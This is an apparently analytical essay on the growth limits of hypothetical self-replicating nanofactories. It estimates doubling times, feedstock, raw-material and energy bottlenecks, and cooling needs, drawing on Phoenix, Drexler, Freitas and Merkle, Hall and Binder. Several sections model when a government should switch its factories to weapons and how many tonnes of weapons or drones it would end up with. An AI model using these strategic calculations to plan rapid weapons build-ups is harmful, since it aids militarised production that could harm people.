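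Each fabricator makes one block of its own size, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Convergent assembly then joins the blocks in 19 stages into a cube that is 10.5 centimetres across and weighs up to 4 kg. The bottom of the factory contains about 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> production modules, each with a computer, 8,192 working fabricators and 4,930 spares. The spares are needed because natural radiation would constantly break some of the machinery.

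The factory would measure about 1 × 1 × 0.5 metres and weigh 9.4 kg. Fabricators and computers make up 7 kg of that, interior walls and joining machinery about 1 kg each, and bracing and the outer shell the rest. The weight excludes coolant, for which the design leaves 0.23 cubic metres of gaps. If the coolant were about as dense as water, filling those gaps would take over 200 kg of it from an outside source.

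Phoenix assumes a production cycle of three hours. A fabricator can make its own mass in one cycle, but the factory takes longer to copy itself because its walls, spares, computers and joining machinery also need copying and don't place any atoms. At 4 kg per cycle, a 9.4 kg factory takes three cycles, and Phoenix allows another for replacing blocks damaged by radiation. The detailed calculation gives three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. The paper's overview gives "as little as fifteen hours", while the summary by Freitas and Merkle gives twelve.

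This disagreement is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the cycle time. Phoenix calls the estimate of that time "plausible, though not defensible". It starts from an assembler Merkle designed in 1999, which would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle thought the mechanism could run ten times faster with a better control system, and perhaps much faster still with care, which would cut the cycle to about 15 minutes. Four cycles would take about an hour at the highest of these speeds and six and a half days at the lowest.

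Phoenix also estimates how long it would take to get from a single fabricator to the first full-sized factory. Engineers would build about 60 devices in sequence, each roughly twice as large as the one that built it, which would take about 40 days if every design worked first time. New machinery seldom does, and if each device needed just one week of fixes, the debugging alone would take more than a year. Phoenix replies that most of the devices are near-copies of their predecessors and that quick production makes mistakes quick to correct. Both points are reasonable, but the 40-day estimate still leaves no time for debugging. The blogger selenite0 accepted that the basic design could probably work but thought it would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not be copied at anything like the advertised speed.

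### What repeated doubling does

If a stock of *N*<sub>0</sub> factories doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days the number of factories is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>.

The table compares Drexler's target with copying times of one day and one year. The one-day time comes from Phoenix's illustration of a billion factories in a month. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates about one year for the first fully automated robot factories.

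| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Time to grow a million-fold | Time to grow a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> times | 2.3 days | 3.5 days |
| One day | 128 times | 20 days | 30 days |
| One year | 1.3% | 20 years | 30 years |

The growth in the top row can't continue for long. A 1 kg factory that doubled every 10,000 seconds for a week would grow to about a third of the mass of the Earth's atmosphere. Freitas and Merkle list what exponential growth requires: plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere to put waste, enough room, and machines that last long enough to reproduce. Room can run out early. If hexagonal factories stay where they were built, packed side by side on a flat surface, doubling stops after about five generations because the factories in the middle have no free sides, and only those at the edge can add new ones.

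People can carry desktop factories elsewhere, but that takes time, which lengthens *T*. Suppose each new factory waits a day to be delivered and connected, while the older ones keep copying. A copying time of 10,000 seconds then gives a doubling time of about ten hours. Shortening the doubling time from a year to a day brings a billion-fold increase forward by thirty years, while shortening it from a day to 10,000 seconds saves less than four more weeks. For most military purposes, the important question is whether the doubling time is nearer a day or a year, and Drexler's most ambitious figure could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer.

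Doubling time can also be shorter than copying time, if the finished sections of a half-built factory can help to build the rest. Freitas and Merkle show that, in the limit, the stock of machinery grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) instead of 2 in each copying time. After 20 copying times, one factory has become nearly 500 million factories' worth of machinery instead of one million. Phoenix's factory would gain little from this, because it emerges folded up and can't start work until it has opened out.

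### When to switch to weapons

A nanofactory isn't making weapons while it copies itself, so a government with a deadline has to decide when its factories should stop copying themselves and start making weapons.

Suppose it begins with a mass *M*<sub>0</sub> of factories, each able to make its own mass of either factories or weapons in time *T*. It copies factories until time *s* and then makes only weapons until the deadline *D*. The mass of weapons is

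*W* = *M*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*s*/*T*</sup> × (*D* − *s*)/*T*.

Waiting longer increases the first factor but leaves less time for production. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives *D* − *s* = *T*/ln 2, or about 1.44*T*. The best plan is therefore to build only factories until about one and a half doubling times before the deadline, however distant the deadline is.

For example, if factories take one day to double and two days are left, the government can make weapons on both days, or double its factories on the first day and make weapons at twice the rate on the second. Both plans produce the same number of weapons. With more than two days left, spending another day on copying produces more weapons.

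Suppose a government starts with a single 1 kg factory and has 30 days until a deadline. If it copies factories until day 28 and then switches to making weapons, it will end up with about 540,000 tonnes of weapons. If it switches on day 15, it will have only 490 tonnes. An inspector who arrived just before the switch on day 28 would find no weapons, but would probably notice the 268,000 tonnes of factories.

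Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, calculates when machines should switch from copying themselves to making the product, if the goal is to finish a fixed quantity as soon as possible. They should switch when their total size reaches 69% of the size of the job. In Hall's example, a robot arm that copies itself in about 28 hours has to build a system 200,000 times its size. Working alone, the arm would need over 600 years. If it and its descendants first copy themselves for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 arms finish the job three weeks after the first arm starts.

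Governments seldom know when the next war will start, but making weapons early leaves fewer factories to copy themselves. If the government in the 30-day example always assigned half its factories to weapons, its stock of factories would grow by half each day instead of doubling. It would have some weapons from the start, but it would finish with about 190 tonnes of them, less than a two-thousandth of what the best plan produces.

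The doubling time also determines whether self-copying affects a war at all. If the doubling time is one day, the final switch from copying factories to making weapons comes about 35 hours before the deadline. If it is one year, the switch comes about 17 months before, so a government that expected to fight sooner should put its existing factories straight onto weapons. This generously assumes that a weapon is as easy to make, per kilogram, as another factory.

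### How living things compare

Organisms are the only self-copying systems that routinely build themselves from simple chemicals, so they offer a check on these numbers. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed artificial systems. The trend is

copying time in seconds = 1.78 × 10<sup>7</sup> × *M*<sup>1/4</sup>,

where *M* is the mass in kilograms. It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10<sup>−15</sup> kg and nearly seven months for a 1 kg animal. Drexler's target for a 1 kg factory is some 1,800 times faster than the trend. For Phoenix's 9.4 kg factory the trend gives about a year, so a twelve-hour copying time is roughly 700 times faster. Freitas and Merkle think it likely that artificial systems could beat living ones of the same size by a factor of ten to a hundred, or perhaps more, at the price of using more power for their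 size. That would not be enough.

A vat of bacteria may be a better comparison than an animal, because a nanofactory would consist of vast numbers of tiny machines working side by side. Many bacteria double in under an hour when well fed, and a kilogram of them can double as fast as a milligram if every cell gets enough food and oxygen. So molecular machinery can process its own mass within Drexler's time limit, although bacteria don't arrange their output into a large object that someone else has designed.

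The research organisation Forethought makes a similar point about industry as a whole in what it labels a rough research note. Bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, so it looks at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable guess at the fastest doubling time for machines that can rebuild a modern economy.

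Having a brain seems an odd test, since a nanofactory could take its instructions from a computer elsewhere and wouldn't need to grow up, find food or avoid predators. Rats are also a poor match because they make only more rats. The comparison is more useful as a warning about complexity, because animals that do more take longer to copy themselves. No known organism copies itself as fast as a bacterium and can make anything like the range of products a factory can.

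### Speed against generality

Hall's model helps to explain the conflict. A second identical arm doubles a machine's speed but also doubles the machinery to copy, so the copying time stays the same. Specialised arms do better, because a device that performs one task can be simpler and faster than a general one. Hall's general-purpose arm places only 100 atoms per second and copies itself in 28 hours. The much larger system in the same paper consists of about 100 "molecular mills", miniature assembly lines that each make one kind of part, and would copy itself in two milliseconds. Hall chose the two as extremes. Getting from the slower speed to the faster would take about 25 successive designs, each copying itself in half the time of the last. Hall expected engineers to run out of designs well before supplies of material, energy or instructions set the limit.

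The two-millisecond figure also depends on 100 kinds of part being enough. Phoenix rejected mills because each station performs a single operation, nobody has counted how many stations a complete factory would need, and every change to a product might require new ones. Phoenix instead chose slower programmable fabricators, which can switch products by loading a different file.

Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, suspected that no design could escape the trade-off between speed and self-sufficiency. Bacteria copy themselves quickly but rely on other organisms for their food. The simplest truly self-sufficient living thing may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. Szabo expected molecular machines to follow the same pattern, with fast robots that make one class of product but can't reproduce. A nanofactory supplied with purified feedstock is closer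 to the bacterium, so the lichen's slow growth is a reason to doubt only that everything the nanofactory depends on, including the chemical plants that make its feedstock, could grow quickly.

Szabo's other worry was the last 1% of parts, which engineers call "vitamins" when a self-copying machine has to get them from outside. Adding equipment to make them can create a need for still more parts, but relying on outside suppliers can limit growth. Suppose 1% of Phoenix's factory, or 94 grams, had to come from an ordinary supplier who could deliver one tonne a day, enough for about 10,600 new factories. A stock that doubled every day would reach this limit in two weeks and then grow by only 10,600 factories a day. The billionth factory would arrive after about 260 years instead of a month.

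Phoenix keeps the list of parts short by building nearly everything from plain diamond blocks, using only carbon and hydrogen in bulk. This makes self-copying more plausible, but the fast copying time then applies only to diamond machinery, not to explosives, nuclear material or many electronic components.

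## Would raw materials run short?

Carbon would stay plentiful for a long time. The tighter limits are how fast anyone could purify and deliver it, and what a factory that works mostly in carbon can make. A country with nanofactories and a gas field would have most of the material it needed for airframes, but would still have to get uranium for a warhead elsewhere.

### How much carbon is there?

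The main input would be a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, according to *What is a Nanofactory?* from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle founded. *Unbounding the Future*, a popular 1991 book by Drexler and two co-authors, put the price of such bulk chemicals at tens of cents per kilogram.

A billion kilograms (a million tonnes) of product would weigh about as much as ten large aircraft carriers. The table shows how long today's industries take to produce that much carbon. The oil row takes its figure of 100 million barrels a day from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder on how fast an automated economy could grow. The other rows use rounded world totals.

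| Source | Yearly output | Carbon in it | Time to supply a million tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 5 billion tonnes | 4.2 billion tonnes | 2 hours |
| Natural gas | 4 trillion cubic metres | 2.1 billion tonnes | 4 hours |
| Plastics | 400 million tonnes | 300 million tonnes | 29 hours |

The 30-day build-up in the last section, which ended with about 800,000 tonnes of factories and weapons, would therefore use less than two hours of the world's oil production.

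Soon after that, though, repeated doubling would require more carbon than the oil industry supplies. A million tonnes of factories that doubled every day would need a million tonnes of carbon on the first day and 16 million on the fifth, while all the world's oil wells together supply less than 12 million a day. Known fossil fuel reserves contain a trillion tonnes of carbon, enough for about 20 doublings, so nearly all of it would still be in the ground when the wells fell behind.

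### What a wrong molecule does

Drexler's proposed intake is a "sorting rotor", a disc about 14 nanometres across with a dozen pockets around its rim. Each pocket is shaped to hold one kind of molecule. As the disc turns, it carries the molecule from the liquid outside to the chamber inside, where a rod pushes it out of the pocket. A wrong molecule of similar shape might get stuck in the pocket, or get through and spoil a tool or the product.

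Even very clean chemicals contain many impurities. Each device in Drexler's 1 kg factory takes in a million molecules a second. If the feedstock were acetylene with one wrong molecule in a million, each device would take in a wrong one about every second. Freitas and Merkle say that a simple intake needs feedstock that is "by present standards, very pure", and that larger machines need lower error rates because they take in more molecules.

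The proposed remedy is to put many rotors in series. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, reports that Drexler's cascades would let through fewer than one wrong molecule in 10<sup>15</sup>. At that purity, only about one device in 100,000 would receive a wrong molecule while the factory built a kilogram of product, and Phoenix's design has ample spares to cover the loss. The purifier could also be small. A rotor contains about 100,000 atoms and sorts a million molecules a second, which is as many as one device consumes. Ten rotors for every device would add a million atoms per device, and the factory's design allows 20 billion.

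All of this is still theoretical. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* lists, as work still to be done, a detailed design for a pump that admits one kind of molecule and keeps out oxygen and water. It also includes the problem of stray gas inside the factory. In a typical laboratory ultra-high vacuum, an exposed reactive tool would last about 1,000 seconds on average before a stray molecule might spoil it. If the tool is exposed for a millionth of a second per operation, that is one failure per billion operations, a rate still about a hundred times too high for the flawless micrometre-wide cube discussed earlier. Very small sealed chambers would help, because at that pressure a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres contains less than one stray molecule on average.

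Early machines would probably need raw materials that had already been purified. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's simplest assembler as floating in a solution of molecules "prepared by conventional chemical synthesis". Growth in the number of such assemblers would therefore depend on the growth of the chemical industry.

### The slower stage sets the pace

Chemical plants consist of steel vessels, compressors and pipes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most factories take one to two years to build, and that even Tesla's Shanghai plant, built unusually quickly, took 168 days. Phoenix's nanofactory, by contrast, would copy itself in about half a day.

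Suppose a government has a 1 kg nanofactory that doubles every day and a plant that purifies 100 tonnes of feedstock a day. The government can double the plant's capacity every year. If a kilogram of feedstock makes a kilogram of product, each day's output is the smaller of what the factories can process and what the plant can deliver.

The plant does not limit production for the first 17 days. By then the factories weigh 131 tonnes and could use 131 tonnes of feedstock a day, but the plant has grown only enough to deliver 103. From then on, the supply of feedstock limits production, and total output reaches a million tonnes after 4.3 years instead of 30 days. Using Drexler's faster nanofactories would shorten that time by less than a day.

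The shortage also changes when the government should switch to weapons. Once the plant's output is the limit, extra factories would have no feedstock, so the government should stop copying them on day 17. By day 30 it would have about 1,360 tonnes of weapons, compared with 540,000 tonnes if feedstock were unlimited.

A government could get around this by starting with more feedstock. If nanofactories could purify ordinary industrial chemicals themselves, the government could divert the output of a large petrochemical plant that already makes a million tonnes a year, and have about 22,000 tonnes of weapons by day 30. It could also stockpile a million tonnes of liquid hydrocarbon, enough for the whole 30-day programme. That would fill three or four of the largest oil tankers in common use, though inspectors might notice it. The bottleneck is therefore much more serious for a group that has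 to buy specially purified chemicals than for a state with an oil industry and time to prepare.

Nanofactories might also make parts for new chemical plants, which would shorten the plants' doubling time. Whatever still grew slowly, such as wells, pipelines or power stations, would then set the limit. Binder proves a general version of this in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each industry has a payback time, the time its equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it uses indirectly. The longest payback time among necessary industries limits how fast the whole economy can grow, even if everything else is free.

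### What carbon can replace

Carbon is unusually versatile. Phoenix cites a measured tensile strength of 60 gigapascals for diamond, more than a hundred times that of ordinary structural steel, and diamond is less than half as dense. The joints between blocks would be weaker, but a product could probably still do without most of its steel and aluminium. Some forms of carbon also conduct electricity. Phoenix's motors run on electric charge, so they don't need the copper windings or rare-earth magnets of ordinary motors, and the design's computers could use sliding diamond rods instead of silicon chips.

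Other products need other elements, which mechanosynthesis can't make. Chemistry rearranges the electrons around atoms, but the number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is, and no chemical process changes that number. *Unbounding the Future* says of waste that "if arsenic comes out, arsenic must have gone in". Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, would still have to come from mines, reactors and enrichment plants. Nuclear weapons are therefore the clearest exception to the idea that a nanofactory could make an arsenal from natural gas.

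The same book says that rare elements would be avoidable, or useful only in traces. But at ten parts per million, a million tonnes of products would contain ten tonnes of an element. That is negligible next to tin reserves of about six million tonnes, though it is more than the seven or eight tonnes of iridium the world produces in a year.

A supply of an element is also useful only if the nanofactory can handle that element. The Nanofactory Collaboration still lists extending mechanosynthesis beyond carbon and hydrogen as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a product that needs a tungsten part or an ordinary chip would have to wait for existing industry to make that component.

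### Binder's case that scarcity is not a hard barrier

The most careful recent estimate of how far mining would limit such industries concerns an economy run by AI and ordinary robots, without nanofactories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that AI can do all the work people do. Using US government tables of what every industry buys from every other, it estimates that the economy would double about once a year. Forethought, introducing an interview with Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), summarises one of the conclusions as saying that scarcity of raw materials "isn't a hard barrier".

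Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. As the best ores run out, miners have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two or three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. That would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about 10.6 months to 10.8.

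Substitution would also ease shortages. Copper is probably the most important constraint among the metals, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that aluminium, which is far more abundant, can replace it in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large as a copper one but weighs half as much. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, is harder to obtain because it occurs mixed with other rare earths. Miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material to get it, and magnets without rare earths are much weaker. Oil, unlike these metals, would run short. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and the economy would have to switch to other fuels.

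One reader of the series objected that gold is fairly important in electronics, and calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the ores have run out. Electronics uses less than a tenth of the gold sold each year, and most of the gold ever mined still exists as jewellery, coins and bars, so manufacturers would have plenty to melt down before turning to common rock.

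A reader raised a more serious objection, expecting advanced chip factories to be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. Binder replied that they are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that building more of them can make up for their long construction times. The reader doubted that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and thought the trouble might come after a few doublings. Binder is right that a small industry is cheap to expand, but the objection was about delay, and a small but essential industry can delay all the others, as the feedstock plant did. The argument would matter less for nanofactories that could build their own computers.

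Binder's estimate is good evidence that the Earth contains enough metal for several doublings, but much weaker evidence about how quickly that metal could be mined. Ten annual doublings give mining companies a decade to open new pits, while ten daily doublings give them ten days. Ten doublings would multiply an economy by about a thousand, but Binder's figures for metals only go up to a factor of ten. At that point, miners would be working ore that is about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can pick out, so extracting it means breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Rapid growth in nanofactories would therefore have to rely on carbon, stockpiled metal, or scrap.

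### When a general-purpose factory pays

Needing few kinds of input is an advantage only if making things that way is worth the cost. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson compares the choice between general-purpose and specialized factories to the history of computing. A chip designed for one task is faster than a general-purpose computer and uses fewer transistors and less energy. General-purpose computers mostly displaced such chips anyway, because mass production made them cheap and writing a program is easier than designing a new device. To displace specialized factories, general-purpose ones would likewise have to save more on design and retooling than they wasted in time, energy and materials.

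This can be put as a break-even quantity. If a specialised production line costs *F*<sub>s</sub> to set up and *c*<sub>s</sub> per item, and a general factory costs *F*<sub>g</sub> and *c*<sub>g</sub>, the general factory is cheaper for any run shorter than

(*F*<sub>s</sub> − *F*<sub>g</sub>) ÷ (*c*<sub>g</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>).

Suppose the specialised line costs $10 million to set up and $100 per item, while the general factory costs $100,000 to program and $300 per item. The general factory is cheaper up to about 50,000 items. With numbers like these, a nanofactory would be better suited to missiles and aircraft, which governments buy by the hundred or the thousand, than to ammunition, which they buy by the million.

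Hanson expects production to move close to the customer when transport is expensive and factories need almost no human attention, even to diagnose and repair faults. If the factories are also cheap enough to sit idle most of the time, as home computers do, the main remaining costs per item are energy, inputs, waste disposal, marketing and regulation. Self-copying is one way factories could become that cheap. The analysis, which Hanson calls very preliminary, deals with ordinary commerce. A government under blockade would accept a much higher cost per item if it could make spare parts from its own natural gas.

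General factories are a poor choice for making feedstock, because everyone would want the same few chemicals in enormous quantities. Specialised plants next to gas fields or ports would probably go on making them. Even if production spread to thousands of small workshops, it could still depend on a few large chemical works that expand slowly.

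## How far does waste heat limit production?

Heat would limit how many weapons nanofactories could make each day, but the limit is high. If each kilogram of product took 20 megajoules to make, a site with a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could make some 4,300 tonnes a day. At ten times the energy per kilogram, it could make 430 tonnes. Heat rules out the wildest forecasts, in which factories keep doubling for a week, but would still allow an enormous arsenal.

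The calculation needs only one equation:

power = energy cost per kilogram × kilograms made per second.

At 20 MJ per kilogram, a factory that makes 1 kg every 10,000 seconds uses 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. The factory has to get rid of the part of that energy that turns into heat, or it will get hotter until something fails.

### Where the heat comes from

Phoenix drew up an atom-by-atom energy budget for the tabletop factory in zeptojoules (zJ). One zeptojoule is 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and the random jiggling of an atom at room temperature involves about 4 zJ.

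Forming a bond in diamond releases about 556 zJ. Each carbon atom has four bonds, each shared with a neighbour, so an atom's share is about 1,100 zJ. As a bond forms, it pulls the tool towards the workpiece. If the machinery is stiff enough for the tool to approach gradually, that pull can drive the motor backwards and return the energy. If the tool snaps into place, the energy turns into heat. Phoenix assumes that it snaps, and allows for 1,000 zJ of heat per atom.

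Friction is the largest source of waste heat, at about 4,000 zJ. Some of it comes from the fabricator's moving parts and the rest from the sliding rods that carry its instructions, about 400 bits per atom. The computers add 1,000 zJ. Motors would add very little if they are as efficient as Phoenix expects, which is more than 99%. At 99% efficiency, a motor that draws a kilowatt would give off 10 watts of heat, compared with 200 watts at 80% efficiency.

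The three main items total 6,000 zJ per atom. To be cautious, Phoenix rounds this up to 10,000 zJ, or 500 MJ per kilogram.

Nobody has measured these losses in a working nanofactory, and friction is the most uncertain of them. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, argues that mechanical nanocomputers have more kinds of friction than Drexler allowed for, and that friction in other nanomachines is still poorly understood. Where drag is proportional to speed, halving a machine's speed halves the energy it loses to drag on each movement. An owner with plenty of factories but not much cooling could therefore run them slowly, although the factories would then take longer to copy themselves.

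### How much energy does a kilogram take?

Drexler's popular estimate in *Unbounding the Future* (available online from the Foresight Institute) is that making a block of product would take about as much energy as is released by burning the same mass of wood or coal. Dry wood releases about 19 MJ per kilogram, hence the round figure of 20 MJ per kilogram.

*Nanosystems* gives a much wider range. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes the book's figure of about 100 MJ per kilogram for methods not specially designed to save energy. The book's theoretical minimum is 0.1 MJ per kilogram, for a factory in which nearly every step is reversible and the machinery recovers almost all the energy it puts in.

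The book's worked example falls between the two. By Rintamaki's account, it makes a kilogram of product in about an hour and gives off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, or 4 MJ per kilogram. It needs no outside power because it burns the hydrogen in its hydrocarbon feedstock. According to Freitas, a process of this kind releases 17 MJ when it turns feedstock and oxygen into a kilogram of diamond-like parts. About 5 MJ of that is lost, and 12 MJ comes out as surplus power. Joining the parts into larger objects then uses some energy.

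So a factory can produce more electricity than it uses and still need cooling. The surplus also turns into heat wherever somebody uses it, which brings the total back to 17 MJ, close to the popular estimate. A factory that started from carbon dioxide would instead have to put in at least 33 MJ per kilogram, all of which would remain in the diamond as chemical energy.

| Type of production | Energy cost or heat, MJ per kg | Power at 1 kg per 10,000 seconds |
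|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible factory | 0.1 | 10 W |
| Worked example in *Nanosystems* (heat inside the factory) | 4 | 400 W |
| Popular estimate, like burning wood or coal | about 20 | 2 kW |
| *E. coli* bacteria growing on glucose | 48 | 4.8 kW |
| Factory not designed to save energy | 100 | 10 kW |
| Early tabletop design | 500 | 50 kW |

The bacterial figure, from Freitas and Merkle, is a useful check because bacteria are molecular factories that already exist. Freitas also compares nanofactories with plants, which take in about 38 MJ for every kilogram of carbon they fix, and doubts that early nanofactories would do much better. The plant figure is poor evidence about waste heat, because burning sugar that contains a kilogram of carbon releases about 40 MJ, so the 38 MJ is mostly energy that the plant stores.

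An early factory would probably be near the bottom of the table, because its designers would be trying just to make it work. Later ones might well reach 20 MJ. The 0.1 MJ figure depends on chemistry that nobody has demonstrated, so it would be unwise to plan around it.

### Cooling the inside of a factory

A factory produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through a surface. Doubling every dimension gives it eight times the heat but only four times the outer surface. Coolant therefore has to flow through a large factory, not just around it.

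Open Philanthropy's list of *Nanosystems* targets includes cooling a system that gives off about 100,000 watts in one cubic centimetre, which is like running fifty kettles inside a sugar cube. Drexler proposes using a light hydrocarbon, such as pentane, full of capsules of ice less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Melting ice absorbs a lot of heat without getting warmer. On figures from Freitas, a litre of the mixture with 40% ice by volume absorbs about 120 kilojoules, while a litre of water that warms by 10 °C absorbs only 42. Even so, about 0.8 litres of coolant would have to pass through the cubic centimetre every second.

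The coolant would travel through a branching network, much as blood does. A wide supply pipe splits repeatedly into narrower ones, until fine channels run close to every hot part. Heat crosses the thin channel walls and melts the ice. The channels then merge into a return pipe, which takes the coolant to a refrigerator outside.

Narrow channels collect heat well because the heat has only a short way to travel. Heat takes about seven seconds to spread through a millimetre of water but only seven millionths of a second to spread through a micrometre. But narrow channels are hard to pump liquid through. In Phoenix's factory, the coolant runs through channels measuring 1 by 16 micrometres. A channel twice as long has twice the resistance, and the coolant also has to move twice as fast to carry away twice the heat, so the pressure needed rises with the square of the channel's length. Phoenix divides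 the factory into eight separately cooled slabs, which reduces the pressure by a factor of 64, from nearly 400 atmospheres to about six.

Chip designers have found a similar solution. Engineers at Purdue University (2017) built a cooler with channels 10 to 15 thousandths of a millimetre wide, and avoided the pumping problem by using many short parallel channels fed by a branching manifold. Another engineer told Scientific American that such designs would increasingly resemble the body's capillaries.

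Existing coolers still remove far less heat per unit area than Drexler's proposed branching network, which a web page called *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* puts at 10,000 watts per square centimetre. IT Jungle's *IBM Researchers Borrow from Mother Nature to Cool Chips* (2006) describes an early water-jet system that removed up to 370 watts per square centimetre, and laboratory coolers have since passed 1,000.

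The ice capsules are also risky. They would have to freeze and thaw repeatedly without bursting, clumping together or blocking a channel. Tiny drops of pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C, so each capsule would also need something to trigger freezing. A leak would affect more than the cooling, because in Phoenix's design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, the same fluid delivers the feedstock. Rintamaki found the arithmetic for the coolant sound, but noted that it would work at the melting point of ice, not at the 300 kelvin (27 °C) specified in the target.

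A nanofactory like the one in the weapons argument wouldn't need such extreme cooling. Phoenix's factory gives off about 200 kilowatts of heat, but it is mostly empty space, so this comes to less than one watt per cubic centimetre. Less than two litres of the ice mixture per second would cool the whole machine. A 2-kilowatt factory with a volume of one litre would produce 2 watts per cubic centimetre, which ordinary liquid cooling could probably remove.

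Internal cooling becomes a hard limit for much faster machines. Hall's hypothetical system of molecular mills, which copies itself in two milliseconds, would give off 10 billion watts per kilogram if making each kilogram released 20 MJ of heat. Drexler's cooling network could remove only about a hundredth of that from a machine as dense as water. Foresight Institute's *More energy* quotes a *Nanosystems* figure of more than 10<sup>15</sup> watts per cubic metre for the power of the motors. Motors that wasted 1% of this power would produce about a hundred times as much heat as the network could remove, so they would have to take up very little of the factory or run far below full power.

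### Power and water for a site

Electricity is a tighter limit than internal cooling. In the 30-day build-up described earlier, a 1 kg factory doubles every day until there are 268,000 tonnes of factories, which make 540,000 tonnes of weapons in the last two days. The factories need 62 gigawatts at 20 MJ per kilogram, roughly the average output of all the power stations in France, and about 1,600 gigawatts at Phoenix's 500 MJ per kilogram, nearly half the world's electricity.

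A government with one gigawatt to spare would get much less. Its factories could use the whole supply by day 22, so it would stop copying them and switch to weapons, and by day 30 it would have about 34,000 tonnes. At 200 MJ per kilogram the factories would reach the limit on day 19, and the total would be 4,900 tonnes. By weight alone, those totals are equivalent to 3.4 million and 490,000 drones of 10 kg each. (Explosives and other parts that the factories couldn't make would have to come from elsewhere.)

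Both totals are far below 540,000 tonnes, but either would still be a formidable arsenal. A tenfold increase in the energy needed for manufacturing reduces the government's weapons output only sevenfold, because the factories reach the heat limit sooner and have more time left to make weapons.

A gas supply might replace the grid connection if factories could burn part of their feedstock, as in Drexler's example. The gas and oxygen would have to arrive fast enough, and the site would still have to get rid of the heat.

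Cooling water is a manageable problem. A gigawatt of heat warms 24 cubic metres of water per second by 10 °C, or boils away about half a cubic metre per second. Large power stations on coasts and rivers already shed more than a gigawatt of heat. The full 62 gigawatts would need about 1,500 cubic metres per second, nearly the average flow of the Rhône, so a government would have to use the sea or spread the factories over many sites. If it used the ice coolant, it would also have to pay to refreeze the ice. On a 27 °C day, refreezing would add at least 10% to the power bill in theory, and several times that with real refrigerators.

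The heat would also be visible to infrared satellites, though a gigawatt data centre gives off just as much.

### Thirty doublings, then forty-six

At Drexler's target doubling time of 10,000 seconds, the factories would outgrow the power supply much sooner. Each factory uses 2 kilowatts. After 30 doublings, or 3.5 days, one factory would have become about a billion, using 2.1 terawatts (trillion watts) in total. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, so the next doubling would need more electricity than the world generates.

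After 46 doublings, or 5.3 days, the factories would use 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. Freitas puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, of which the planet reflects about 31%. The factories would therefore give off more heat than the 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Growth would have to slow long before that.

Multiplying the energy needed per kilogram by ten shifts these dates by only 3.3 doublings, or about nine hours. At 200 MJ per kilogram, the factories reach 2.1 terawatts after 3.1 days and overtake absorbed sunlight at the 43rd doubling, after 5.0 days. The energy needed per kilogram matters much more once the power supply has stopped growing, because it sets the rate of production from then on.

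| Power supply | Rough equivalent | Output per day at 20 MJ/kg | Output per day at 200 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | A medium-sized factory today | 4.3 tonnes | 0.43 tonnes |
| 1 gigawatt | One large reactor | 4,300 tonnes | 430 tonnes |
| 2 terawatts | More than half the world's electricity | 8.6 million tonnes | 860,000 tonnes |
| 1,000 terawatts | One estimate of the planet's limit | 4.3 billion tonnes | 430 million tonnes |

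A modern destroyer weighs about 9,000 tonnes, so by weight a 2-terawatt industry could make nearly a thousand destroyers a day at the lower energy requirement and nearly a hundred at the higher one. No country has that much electricity. The top row may be more worrying, because a group with an ordinary industrial power connection could make 430 drones of 10 kg every day, or 43 at the higher energy requirement.

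### Building power stations as fast as factories

An owner who had used up the existing power supply would have to build more power sources, which take energy to make. A source's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to make. If a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Payback time limits growth here as it does in any industry.

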